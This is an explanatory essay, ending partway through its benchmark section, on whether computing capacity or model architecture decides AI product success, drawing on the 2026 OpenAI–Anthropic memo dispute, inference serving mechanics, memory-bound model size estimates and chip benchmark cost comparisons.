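# Does Computing Capacity or Model Architecture Decide Whether an AI Product Succeeds?

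## The claim, and how a hosted model is served

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, programs that write text and computer code in answer to a request. Most customers use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's chips and is reached over the internet. What a provider can sell depends partly on its compute, meaning all the computing capacity it owns or rents for research, training new models and serving customers. It also depends on the model's architecture, which is how its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) are arranged and used. Architecture doesn't include the model's size or the chips it runs on. Some executives and forecasters hold that compute is the main factor in whether an AI product succeeds, and that architecture matters much less.

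The argument became a public quarrel after Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, sent an internal memo on 12 April 2026 that soon leaked. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) covers the memo's attack on Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, but not its passage on compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products* covers that passage. Dresser wrote that OpenAI had seen the steep growth in demand for compute earlier and had moved faster to meet it, so its customers got higher usage limits, quicker replies and more reliable service. She wrote that Anthropic had bought too little compute, and that its customers could tell from the throttling and patchy availability. According to Ojha's *The Compute Crunch*, Dresser called this a "strategic misstep".

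Four days earlier, OpenAI had made a broader case to its investors under the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes its central claim, that the compute gap between OpenAI and Anthropic matters "because compute is now a product constraint". OpenAI argued that a company short of capacity will eventually struggle to build new products as well as serve its existing ones, while a company with plenty can serve hundreds of millions of people, including many who would never buy an expensive subscription.

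Both documents came from an interested party. Quartz (2026) noted that the two companies were moving toward stock market listings at the time, and Ojha suspected that the leaks were marketing because they flattered their source so much.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already given the opposing view. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) reported that Amodei believed Anthropic might pass OpenAI in revenue within a year, and quoted him as saying, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". Amodei explained that revenue shows up in black on an income statement and a data center in red. A day after the article appeared, he described a "real dilemma" at a New York conference, because data centers can take years to set up and nobody knows how fast the income from them will grow, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms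 Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

Amodei put numbers on the dilemma in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a passage that Ojha quotes at length. Fortune (2026) summarized his comments as a fear that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and a company that believed the forecast would order compute to match, a year or two ahead. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, or grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the company would go bankrupt. Amodei therefore bought less compute than the trend implied and accepted the risk of turning customers away.

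That risk soon materialized. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, reported that Amodei admitted in May that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, seen 80-fold growth on an annualized basis, and had "difficulties with compute" as a result. To relieve the shortage, the company rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that belonged to Elon Musk's rival AI firm. Dresser was therefore right that Anthropic was short of compute, but the shortage was a result of its commercial success. By June, Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, was calling the passage with Amodei's December remark "prophetic".

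By autumn the opposite danger had returned. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, read the company's pre-listing disclosures as a warning that it had committed to very large cloud contracts while its customers remained free to leave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, then reported that the company's third-quarter results showed slower growth and an operating loss.

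### Three versions of the claim

People who say that compute is what counts may mean any of these:

1. The capacity claim: compute limits the quality and price of what a company can offer.
2. The winner claim: compute decides which company wins.
3. The architecture claim: a model's architecture hardly matters.

The capacity claim is the most modest and has the most direct mechanism behind it. It would be less plausible if providers with idle chips rationed their customers anyway, or if a provider with few chips served an equally good model to as many people, as quickly and cheaply as a provider with many. Complaints about service are weaker evidence than they look, because software faults can also cause them. Dresser blamed Anthropic's poor reliability on a lack of compute, yet Anthropic later traced several weeks of degraded performance in Claude Code, its programming tool, to three software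 bugs that had been present since early March (Quiroz-Gutierrez).

The winner claim needs a definition of winning, because commercial success can mean revenue, usage or margin, and the three can point to different companies. When Amodei made the December remark, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and Claude had tens of millions, but Claude was slightly ahead in sales to developers who build on the models. Revenue figures are also disputed. Dresser charged in the memo that Anthropic's accounting inflated its figure by about $8 billion. A company with less compute that overtook a company with more and stayed ahead would count against the claim. But OpenAI told investors that a shortage will *eventually* hold a company back, and no single quarter's results can refute a prediction without a date.

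The capacity claim can be true while the winner claim is false. If every provider is short of chips, all of them lose sales, and customers may still wait for the model they like best.

Nobody in the April exchange quite made the architecture claim. Forecasters who estimate the size of future models from the memory of future chips come closest, because they reason that hardware sets a model's dimensions and designers work within them. Evidence against the claim would be two designs that differ widely in cost or quality on the same chips, or a developer with inferior chips who closes the gap through better design. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave an example close to the second in Kahn's 2025 article, describing the company as "a minor player, comparatively, in terms of our actual compute" that trains leading models by using its chips more efficiently. Such efficiency can come from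 architecture, but also from better training methods, better software or a better choice of chips, so her remark counts more clearly against the winner claim than against the architecture claim.

When compute doesn't explain a product's success, architecture doesn't necessarily explain it either. The same article credits Anthropic's rise with businesses to strong results on coding tasks, a reputation for safety and reliability, and Amazon's cloud business, which offered Claude to its own customers. Dresser wrote in her memo that OpenAI's own bottleneck was capacity, but that the biggest bottleneck in selling AI to businesses was whether customers could put the technology to work across their organizations.

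### Why revenue and compute rise together

The most quotable evidence for the claim that computing capacity decides which AI products win comes from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and gave figures in which both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. She added that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and money faster.

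But revenue also pays for compute, and Friar writes in the same essay that compute makes better models, better models bring adoption, adoption brings revenue, "and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". OpenAI also commits its capital in stages, as it sees signs of real demand. If a company buys chips in step with its sales, the two will rise together even if extra chips would not have increased sales. Friar concedes that the match is loose, with capacity ahead of usage in some months and behind it in others. More compute may well have meant more sales, but the fact that both rose together doesn't establish it.

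Anthropic now spends much of its revenue on computing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly spending was 58% of the quarter's revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

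A good model can also attract both customers and compute, without either causing the other. Businesses chose Claude for its coding, and investors and suppliers noticed the same strengths. Some of Anthropic's largest investors are also its suppliers. Amazon, which had committed $8 billion by late 2025, and Google, which had invested $3 billion, both design AI chips and rent them to Anthropic. Anyone comparing AI developers at that point would have found good models, customers and chips at the same few companies, and would have learned little about which came first.

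Timing helps a little in telling whether capacity causes sales or sales cause capacity. A data center takes a year or two to build, so the capacity a company has today mostly reflects what it expected some time ago, and today's sales can't have caused all of it. But companies can also rent capacity quickly, which weakens this evidence. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1, for example, promised 300 megawatts within a month. Better evidence comes from cases where chips arrive, or fail to arrive, for reasons unrelated to sales, such as a construction delay or a government export ban.

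### One request, from prompt to reply

The capacity claim is also about machinery, so it doesn't have to rest on company accounts. Suppose a lawyer pastes a forty-page contract into a chatbot and asks which clauses allow either side to terminate it.

The provider's software splits the text into tokens, pieces that are on average a little shorter than an English word. Forty pages make perhaps 25,000 tokens. The request then goes to a group of chips that already has the model loaded. An AI chip does arithmetic much faster than ordinary computer memory can supply it with numbers, so the model has to be held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a faster kind mounted right beside the processor. A leading model may have a trillion parameters or more, too many to fit in the HBM of a single chip. Engineers therefore spread it over a scale-up system, a group of chips linked closely enough to act as one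 large accelerator. For years the usual scale-up system was a server with eight chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now also sells a rack with 72 chips.

Many large models use an architecture called a mixture of experts. The model processes each token through a series of layers, and in each layer a small routing component selects a few blocks of parameters, called experts, for that token and skips the rest. The model's total parameters must all fit in memory, while its active parameters are those that any one token uses. Sparsity is the ratio of total to active parameters, so at 8x sparsity a token uses one parameter in eight. Active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic each token needs.

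In the first stage, prefill, the chips process the contract. All 25,000 tokens are available from the start, so the chips can work on many at once. This keeps their processors busy, and the speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chips calculate. The chips also store a record of every token at every layer, called the KV (key-value) cache, which lets the model refer back to the contract without reprocessing all of it.

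The model then writes its answer, a stage called decode. It produces one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips read parameters from HBM, along with the KV cache for the entire contract and the answer so far, and do comparatively little arithmetic with this data. Memory speed therefore limits decode, and much of the processor sits idle. This is a large part of why providers charge several times more for an output token than for an input token, and why long documents make every word of the reply more expensive to produce.

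Reading a trillion parameters from memory to produce one token for one user would be wasteful, so the system advances many requests together as a batch, and a single reading of the model serves them all. A mixture-of-experts model still needs nearly all its experts read at each step, because each request uses only a few but a large batch uses almost all of them. Larger batches make each token cheaper, but they also make each user wait longer because every request has its own KV cache, which occupies HBM and takes time to read. A provider with a fixed model and a fixed set of chips can therefore sell cheap, slow tokens to many people or fast, expensive ones to a few.

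Heavy users strain all of this at once. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to plan, use tools and retry. With each call, it resends a long record of its work or keeps that record open. Ojha estimates that a customer who moves from chatting to agents uses 10 to 100 times more compute, but gives no measurement to support this.

### Two ways to run short

A provider may have too few chips for the number of requests it receives. It can make people queue, cap their use, raise prices, run larger batches, which makes everyone wait longer, or steer customers to a smaller model. More chips of almost any reasonable kind will help, and so will moving chips from other work. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, while most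 of it went to research and development. A company that divides its compute this way has partly chosen how scarce capacity will be for its customers. That may be a good choice if the research produces the next model that people want to buy.

The other possibility is that the provider has plenty of chips, but in groups too small for the model. An eight-chip server of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has 640 gigabytes of HBM. Nvidia's later 72-chip GB200 rack has more than 13 terabytes. When a model is too big for one server, engineers can split it into stages on different servers, but every token must then pass through the servers in turn, waiting at each one while the chips there read their share of the parameters. Buying ten times as many servers lets the provider serve ten times as many people, but each of them still gets the same slow reply. Faster replies require a larger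 scale-up system, faster memory or a smaller model.

The usual measures of compute don't capture this difference. Companies quote gigawatts, the electrical power their data centers draw. Analysts often count in H100-equivalents, which rate other chips by their peak speed relative to one H100. Neither unit reflects how the chips are grouped or how quickly they read memory, and OpenAI's comparison for its investors used only gigawatts. Friar came closer to describing the difference in January, writing that OpenAI trains its most advanced models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines, a division that would make no sense if every gigawatt of hardware were equally useful.

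Architecture affects the two shortages differently. If designers add more experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed, the model generally gets better with hardly any more arithmetic per token, which suits a company with few chips. But it also takes up much more memory. A company whose chips are mostly in older eight-chip servers may find that the model that makes the best use of its limited arithmetic is too large to serve at a speed people will pay for.

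## Calculations: how chip memory limits a model's size, speed and cost

Chipmakers publish their chips' specifications, so an outsider can estimate how large a model can get before it becomes too slow to sell. Vladimir Nesov, who forecasts model sizes, made such an estimate in 2026. He starts from decode, in which the chips read the model from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at every step. The model can therefore be no larger than what the chips can read in the time allowed for each step.

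### From reading time to a maximum size

An H100 has five stacks of HBM. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes and, on Nesov's figures, delivers 0.8 terabytes a second, so the chip takes 20 milliseconds to read its entire memory. A full server also takes 20 milliseconds because its chips all read at once. (Nvidia's rated speed for the whole chip is slightly lower and gives 24 milliseconds, which doesn't change the results below.) The H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, takes 30 milliseconds, a GB200 rack takes 24, and its successor, the GB300 rack, takes 36.

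Nesov then sets a target of 80 tokens a second for each user. If the chips had to go through the whole model once per token, each pass could last only 12.5 milliseconds, and none of these systems can read its memory that fast. Providers get around this with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead for the large model to check. Erdil (2025) explains in *Inference economics of language models* that the large model checks all the drafted tokens in a single pass, which takes little longer than producing one token because the chips read the large model's parameters only once. It accepts or rejects each token based on the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement. This rule guarantees that the text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written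 it alone.

Erdil found that large models in Meta's Llama family typically accept 70% to 90% of the tokens that smaller ones draft. At an 80% acceptance rate, with drafts of four tokens, his formula gives about three tokens per pass. Nesov assumes the same threefold gain, so the chips must complete a pass every 37.5 milliseconds.

Nesov also lets a model too large for one system run in stages on a chain of several. He fills half of each system's memory with parameters and leaves the other half for the KV cache. Let T be the time one system needs to read all its memory, and N the number of systems in the chain. Each pass then has two parts:

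- Every system reads its share of the parameters, which takes half of T. Over the chain that makes N × T/2.
- Every system also reads the caches of the requests it is working on. The requests travel along the chain in N groups, so each system reads only one Nth of its stored caches at a time. Over the chain that makes T/2.

The pass takes (N + 1) × T/2, which must be at most 37.5 milliseconds, so N + 1 can be at most 75 milliseconds divided by T. For the H100 server, T is 20 milliseconds and the limit is 75/20, or 3.75, so the chain can be at most two long.

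To convert memory into a parameter count, Nesov assumes that providers store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. Since the parameters use half of the memory, the chain can hold one parameter for every byte of its total memory. Two H100 servers have 1.28 trillion bytes of memory, so they can serve a model with about 1.3 trillion total parameters.

| System | Memory | Time to read it all | 75 ms ÷ reading time | Longest chain | Largest model (total parameters) |
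|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 3.75 | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 2.5 | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 14 TB | 24 ms | 3.1 | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 20 TB | 36 ms | 2.1 | 1 | 20 trillion |

The bound is about twenty times higher for the GB200 rack than for the H100 server. A factor of nine comes from linking 72 chips instead of eight, and the rest comes from each chip's larger memory.

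But it falls from the H100 to the H200 and from the GB200 to the GB300, even though each newer chip has more memory. The newer chip's memory stacks are taller but no faster, so they take longer to read. Two H200 servers in a chain would need 45 milliseconds per pass and deliver 67 tokens a second, which misses the target, so applying Nesov's rule means removing a whole server. Two GB300 racks would deliver 56 tokens a second.

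This drop is partly an artefact of the rule that all the memory must be in use. A GB300 rack reads as fast as a GB200 rack but holds more. Its operator could chain two racks as before and leave the extra memory idle, or use it for the caches of paused conversations. The GB300's limit at 80 tokens a second is therefore at least 27 trillion. Nesov's 20 trillion is the limit only for an operator who wants to use all the memory it has paid for.

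Small changes in the assumptions can also shift the figures abruptly. At 75 tokens a second instead of 80, a third H100 server fits into the chain and the bound rises to 1.9 trillion. If speculative decoding only doubles the speed, as Erdil calculated for Llama 3.1 405B, the bound halves for both the H100 server and the GB200 rack. Only the difference between servers and racks is large enough to remain after such changes.

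### The size that training compute calls for

The bound matters only if developers would otherwise build larger models. They usually start from the compute-optimal size, which is the model size that, paired with the right amount of training data, gives the best result for a given amount of training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), like most of the field, estimates training compute as roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. In a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count.

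Nesov works from a ratio of 40 training tokens per parameter for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Based on his reading of *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), a study of how sparsity changes the best use of training compute, he triples the ratio to 120 tokens per active parameter at 8x sparsity. Training compute then equals 720 times the square of the number of active parameters, so a developer can calculate its best model size from its compute.

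For a 2024 model, Nesov assumes 32,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their peak speed, which comes to 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Dividing by 720 and taking the square root gives 530 billion active parameters, and 8x sparsity makes that 4.2 trillion in total. The other years work the same way:

| Year of model | Training compute (operations) | Active parameters | Total at 8x sparsity | Largest model the systems could serve |
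|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 170 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 900 billion | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |

Training compute grew about tenfold between the 2023 and 2024 models, while providers still served them on eight-chip servers. Nesov therefore concludes that the 2024 models fell furthest below their compute-optimal size. The 2025 row understates how much memory limited models that year, because GB200 racks became plentiful only late in the year, probably too late for OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5. From 2027 on, Nesov expects a shortage of new training text to complicate the calculation.

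The ratio of 40 is open to dispute, but the square root reduces the effect of any error on model size. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) puts the best ratio for fresh data at about 25, based on much smaller models. That ratio would make every model in the table about a quarter larger, and the 2024 model would need 5.3 trillion parameters. A ratio twice as high as Nesov's would make every model about 30% smaller. In both cases, the gap is still widest in 2024.

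Sparsity matters more. With the same 2024 compute, a dense model reaches its compute-optimal size at about 0.9 trillion parameters, which would have fitted on two H100 servers. Developers therefore had enough memory to use all their training compute on a dense model, but not on a sparse one, which Nesov estimates is worth as much as tripling the compute of a dense model. The dense model would also have needed about 70% more arithmetic for each token served.

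Nobody outside the companies knows whether 8x is the right figure, and there may be no right figure. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law to mixture-of-experts models with up to 79 billion total parameters. When they counted only training operations, sparser designs were always better, up to the sparsest in their data, which used about one parameter in 67. When they added the limits of a real cluster, four servers of Nvidia B200 chips running for five days, the sparsest designs ran too inefficiently to finish training in time, and a less sparse design was best. The study covers training, not serving, but it suggests that the best sparsity depends on the machine.

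The compute-optimal size also doesn't account for the cost of serving. A company can train a smaller model for longer than is optimal, paying more for training but saving on every reply. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX and used to work on Google's chips, discussed this in *Reiner Pope*, a 2026 blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose host, Patel, has invested in MatX. Pope's rule of thumb is that the total cost is lowest when a company spends about as much on training as on serving. He called this guesswork, since companies don't publish the numbers. But if it is roughly right, some of the models that Nesov thinks memory held back in 2024 were small because their developers wanted them to be cheap to serve.

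### What one rack can serve

Nesov's method gives a maximum size but no cost. The most detailed public cost calculation is *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) from Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil wrote his paper. It calculates how many tokens a GB200 rack could produce running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes of the rack's 13.4 terabytes. The typical request in this calculation has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

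Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. Each token takes two operations per active parameter, so 8,000 tokens take 512 trillion operations, or 0.7 milliseconds at the rack's peak speed. Attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request. Reading the parameters from memory takes 0.87 milliseconds, but the rack does this only once per batch. For a batch of 100 requests, the arithmetic therefore takes about 100 milliseconds and the memory traffic less than one.

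In decode, the chips read all the parameters again for each of the 1,000 output tokens. These reads take 868 milliseconds in total, regardless of how many requests share the batch. Each request adds about 0.5 milliseconds of KV cache reads and about 0.3 milliseconds of arithmetic. With 100 requests, memory traffic takes about 920 milliseconds and arithmetic about 30, so memory speed limits decode.

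*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) arrives at the same split for a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 on 16 of Nvidia's H20 chips, which have much less arithmetic power than the H100. Memory traffic limits decode there too, while the lower arithmetic power slows prefill.

The processors are mostly idle during decode, so a provider can use that time to start on the next batch's inputs. A full cycle then takes as long as all the arithmetic or all the memory traffic, whichever is longer. For a batch of B requests, Epoch AI puts the memory traffic at 869 + 0.5B milliseconds and the arithmetic at 1.5B milliseconds. All the requests share the fixed 869 milliseconds, so increasing the batch from 100 to 870 requests raises the rack's output from about 109,000 to about 667,000 tokens a second and cuts the cost per token to a sixth. The two times are equal at about 870 requests. Beyond that, the arithmetic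 takes longer, and adding requests lengthens everyone's wait without lowering the cost per token.

Epoch AI's article gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per request in one place, but uses 0.5 to calculate the crossover at 870 requests. Kimi's published dimensions support 0.3, which puts the crossover at nearly 1,100 requests and the peak output at about 770,000 tokens a second. The article's own figures for the peak, 610,000 and 640,000, come from a fuller version of the calculation in which less of the work overlaps, so some difference is expected. The curve has the same shape either way, but 870 is a rough figure.

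Real measurements led to a larger correction. Epoch AI compared its theory with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture, and found that the theory overestimated the chips' output fivefold on average. To fit these measurements, it lowered the chips' arithmetic speed to 65% of peak and their memory speed to 30% of peak, and added 5 milliseconds to every step. These changes cut the rack's estimated output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. The 30% figure also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to one another, which the theory leaves out. The largest runs used much less than a full rack, so the 400,000 figure is an extrapolation.

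Those corrections lower Nesov's bound, because he assumes that the chips read at full speed. At 30% of peak, a full GB200 rack needs 78 milliseconds to read its memory instead of 24. With the 5-millisecond delay and a threefold gain from speculative decoding, it would deliver about 36 tokens a second, far short of 80. But customers evidently accept such speeds, since Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 running at 30 to 35 tokens a second and Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45. At about 35 tokens a second, a single GB200 rack could serve roughly 13 trillion parameters, which is half of Nesov's bound but still more than the 10 trillion that he thinks a 2026 developer would want.

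Long inputs reduce output much more than any of these corrections do. Epoch AI applied its corrected model to all the GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Together, the racks could generate 20 billion tokens a second from 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion from 25,000-token inputs and 500 million from 128,000-token inputs. The same chips therefore produce far fewer tokens when customers move from chatting to using agents, which take longer inputs. Epoch AI also estimates that this capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while its rough measures of demand grow about tenfold. It concludes that a shortage is near or has already begun. This supports the capacity claim, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much of the demand is for large models.

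### Why a large model needs many users

Pope's lecture gives a rule for the batch size at which decode makes full use of both a chip's multipliers and its memory bandwidth. Nvidia's chips can do about 300 multiplications with 4-bit numbers in the time they take to read one 4-bit parameter from memory, so each parameter must be used in about 300 multiplications every time the chips read it. In a dense model, that takes a batch of about 300 requests. In a mixture of experts, each request uses only a fraction of the parameters, so the batch must be about 300 × total parameters ÷ active parameters. Erdil's formula also gives about 300 for an H100 with 8-bit numbers.

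Pope applied the rule to DeepSeek's model with a sparsity of 8 and got a batch of about 2,000. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, a sparsity of 18, so the batch should be about 5,400. The rule gives more than 9,000 for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's figure of 870 is much lower because its calculation also fills the idle processors with the inputs of the next batch, which in its example are eight times as long as the replies.

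Pope compares a batch to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not. The chips need about that long to read their memory once, so a longer interval would leave the memory idle. A user who just misses one batch waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next to start and another 20 for it to finish. The provider pays the same for a nearly empty batch as for a full one. Pope said that serving people one at a time could cost a thousand times more than serving them in full batches. The increase is smaller for a mixture of experts, because the chips don't read many of the experts for a tiny batch, but on the figures above it is still about three hundredfold for Kimi.

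Filling these batches takes many users. In Pope's example, a batch of 2,000 starts about 60 times a second and produces about 128,000 tokens a second, which he estimated was a thousandth of the traffic Google had announced for its Gemini models. With DeepSeek's actual sparsity, the figure would be closer to 350,000 tokens a second. By Epoch AI's corrected figures, a GB200 rack running Kimi at full load needs about 400 new requests a second, or 35 million a day.

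OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exceed this threshold many times over, so it can't explain why one of them beats another. But it puts a startup with few customers at a disadvantage, however good its model is and however many chips it can rent. A sparser design raises the threshold, so companies that already have many customers are best placed to run the sparsest models. Part of the apparent advantage in compute therefore comes from having more customers.

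### Communication between chips

A provider can also speed up its replies by spreading the model over more chips, since each chip then has less data to read from memory. But for every layer of the model, the chips must combine their partial results several times, and each exchange takes some microseconds even if the data is tiny. The exchanges take longer as more chips take part, so beyond some number, adding chips makes replies slower. For Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, Erdil calculates that this point comes at 48 chips, with a top speed of 122 tokens a second using speculative decoding.

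Erdil concludes that the delay in these exchanges, rather than memory speed, is the main obstacle to fast replies when inputs are short. Doubling the memory speed would shorten the time per token by at most 20%. This is compatible with Nesov's argument because the two address different questions. Erdil asks how fast a given model can go, and at high speeds the chips spend much of their time waiting for one another. Nesov asks how large a model can get at a moderate speed, where each pass lasts tens of milliseconds and reading from memory takes up most of it. Erdil's figures support Nesov's starting point. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes, so without speculative decoding more memory would be useless above 41 tokens a second.

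Erdil agrees that memory speed is decisive with long inputs, and the model's architecture then makes a large difference on the same chips. Mistral Large 2, a dense model from the French company Mistral, stores about 360 kilobytes of KV cache per token. With an input of 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache for each token they write. At $2 an hour for an H100, this reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the cache but requires more arithmetic. Erdil puts its cache at 60 kilobytes per token and its cost for slow, long-input work at about a sixth of Mistral's. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 70 kilobytes for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A sixfold saving is as much as several chip generations might bring, which is hard to reconcile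 with the claim that architecture hardly matters.

DeepSeek is also the main counterexample to Nesov's bound. He assumes that all the experts of a layer sit within one scale-up system, but DeepSeek spreads them over many servers. Its technical report describes a decode unit of 40 servers with 320 chips, in which each chip holds a single expert per layer and so has little to read from memory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a later unit of 18 servers with 144 chips. Nesov's bound would permit a chain of two servers. Erdil's calculation also favours spreading the model out. At the speed and price that he thinks suit customers best, DeepSeek-V3 runs on 54 H100s, almost seven servers, with 247 requests in a batch, and delivers 116 tokens a second at $1.10 per million.

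The drawback of this arrangement is that servers must exchange data at every layer for every token. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek calculated the model's theoretical maximum speed under this limit. Each chip handles about 32 tokens at a time and exchanges them with nine experts over links that carry 50 gigabytes a second. Each layer then takes 0.24 milliseconds and the model's 61 layers take 14.76 milliseconds, which allows 67 tokens a second before any gain from speculative decoding. Inside a GB200 rack, where the links are 18 times as fast, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 1,200 tokens a second.

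A pass of 14.76 milliseconds is well within the 37.5 milliseconds that Nesov allows, so his bound doesn't constrain a model of DeepSeek's size. He treats it as a soft limit, and argues that spreading the experts works less well as models grow, because the servers must exchange more data for each token. If this data grows with the square root of the active parameters, and the number of layers and the speed of the links stay the same, Nesov's compute-optimal model for 2024, with 530 billion active parameters, would need at least 56 milliseconds per pass. With a threefold gain from speculative decoding, it could reach 54 tokens a second at best. The 2026 model, with 1.3 trillion active parameters, could reach 34. The 2024 model would have been slow and expensive to serve, but not impossible, so eight-chip servers raise the cost of serving large models more than they limit their size.

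### Undisclosed model sizes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't check whether those models stay within the bound. The best-known rumour puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 1.8 trillion total parameters, above its bound of 1.3 trillion. Nesov's explanation is that speed mattered less before models began to write long chains of reasoning. That is plausible, but if the bound allows such exceptions, a model that exceeds it doesn't disprove it. Elon Musk, a competitor of Anthropic, has guessed that its Sonnet models have about 1 trillion parameters and its larger Opus models about 5 trillion.

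Others infer a model's size from its price. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. It guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price as gross margin while Moonshot sells nearly at cost, and concludes that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi. This method relies on the assumption that larger models cost more to serve, so it can't be used to test whether they do. Open-weight models don't have this problem because anyone can run them on different chips and time them.

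## Benchmarks: the same model on different chips, and different designs on the same chips

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells reports on the chip industry, measures how fast open-weight models run on many kinds of AI chip. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced the tests, now called InferenceX, in October 2025. By August 2026, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), they ran continuously on more than 1,000 chips from Nvidia and its main rival, AMD. SemiAnalysis publishes the code, data and logs, so outsiders can check each result. But the chipmakers' own engineers help tune the software, so the results show what a well-tuned system can do rather than what an average provider gets.

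### How the tests work

In the older, simpler test, every request has about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, like the requests in Epoch AI's calculation. The testers send a system more and more requests at once, which slows each user's replies but raises the output of each chip. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output per chip from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. A comparison between two systems therefore means little unless it states the speed for each user.

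The firm estimates what one chip costs per hour for a large cloud company that owns it, including electricity and the building, and divides by the tokens the chip processes in that time. An H100 costs an estimated $1.17 an hour and processes 554 tokens a second, or 2 million an hour, which comes to $0.59 per million tokens. That count includes input tokens, which are cheap to process and make up eight-ninths of the total, and it assumes that the chip is always busy. The figures are far below what customers pay, so only the ratios between them are useful here.

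The newer test, AgentX, replays 393 recorded sessions in which the firm's staff used Claude Code. SemiAnalysis scrambled the text but kept the pattern of repetition. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. Nearly all the input repeats earlier turns, so a system that still holds the KV cache can skip most of the prefill. These reused tokens evidently count as processed, since costs are around a cent per million tokens.

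### Eight-chip servers and 72-chip racks

The best-covered model is DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 with 671 billion parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3. SemiAnalysis compares the GB200 rack with both the H100 and the H200, and its *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives the H100's costs at 100 tokens a second.

| Tokens a second per user | Older chip | Cost per million tokens, older chip | Cost per million tokens, GB200 rack | Ratio |
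|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | H100 | $0.59 | $0.08 | 7 |
| 77 | H100 | $1.45 | $0.09 | 16 |
| 100 | H100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 |
| 65 | H200 | $0.32 | $0.09 | 4 |
| 99 | H200 | $0.45 | $0.11 | 4 |

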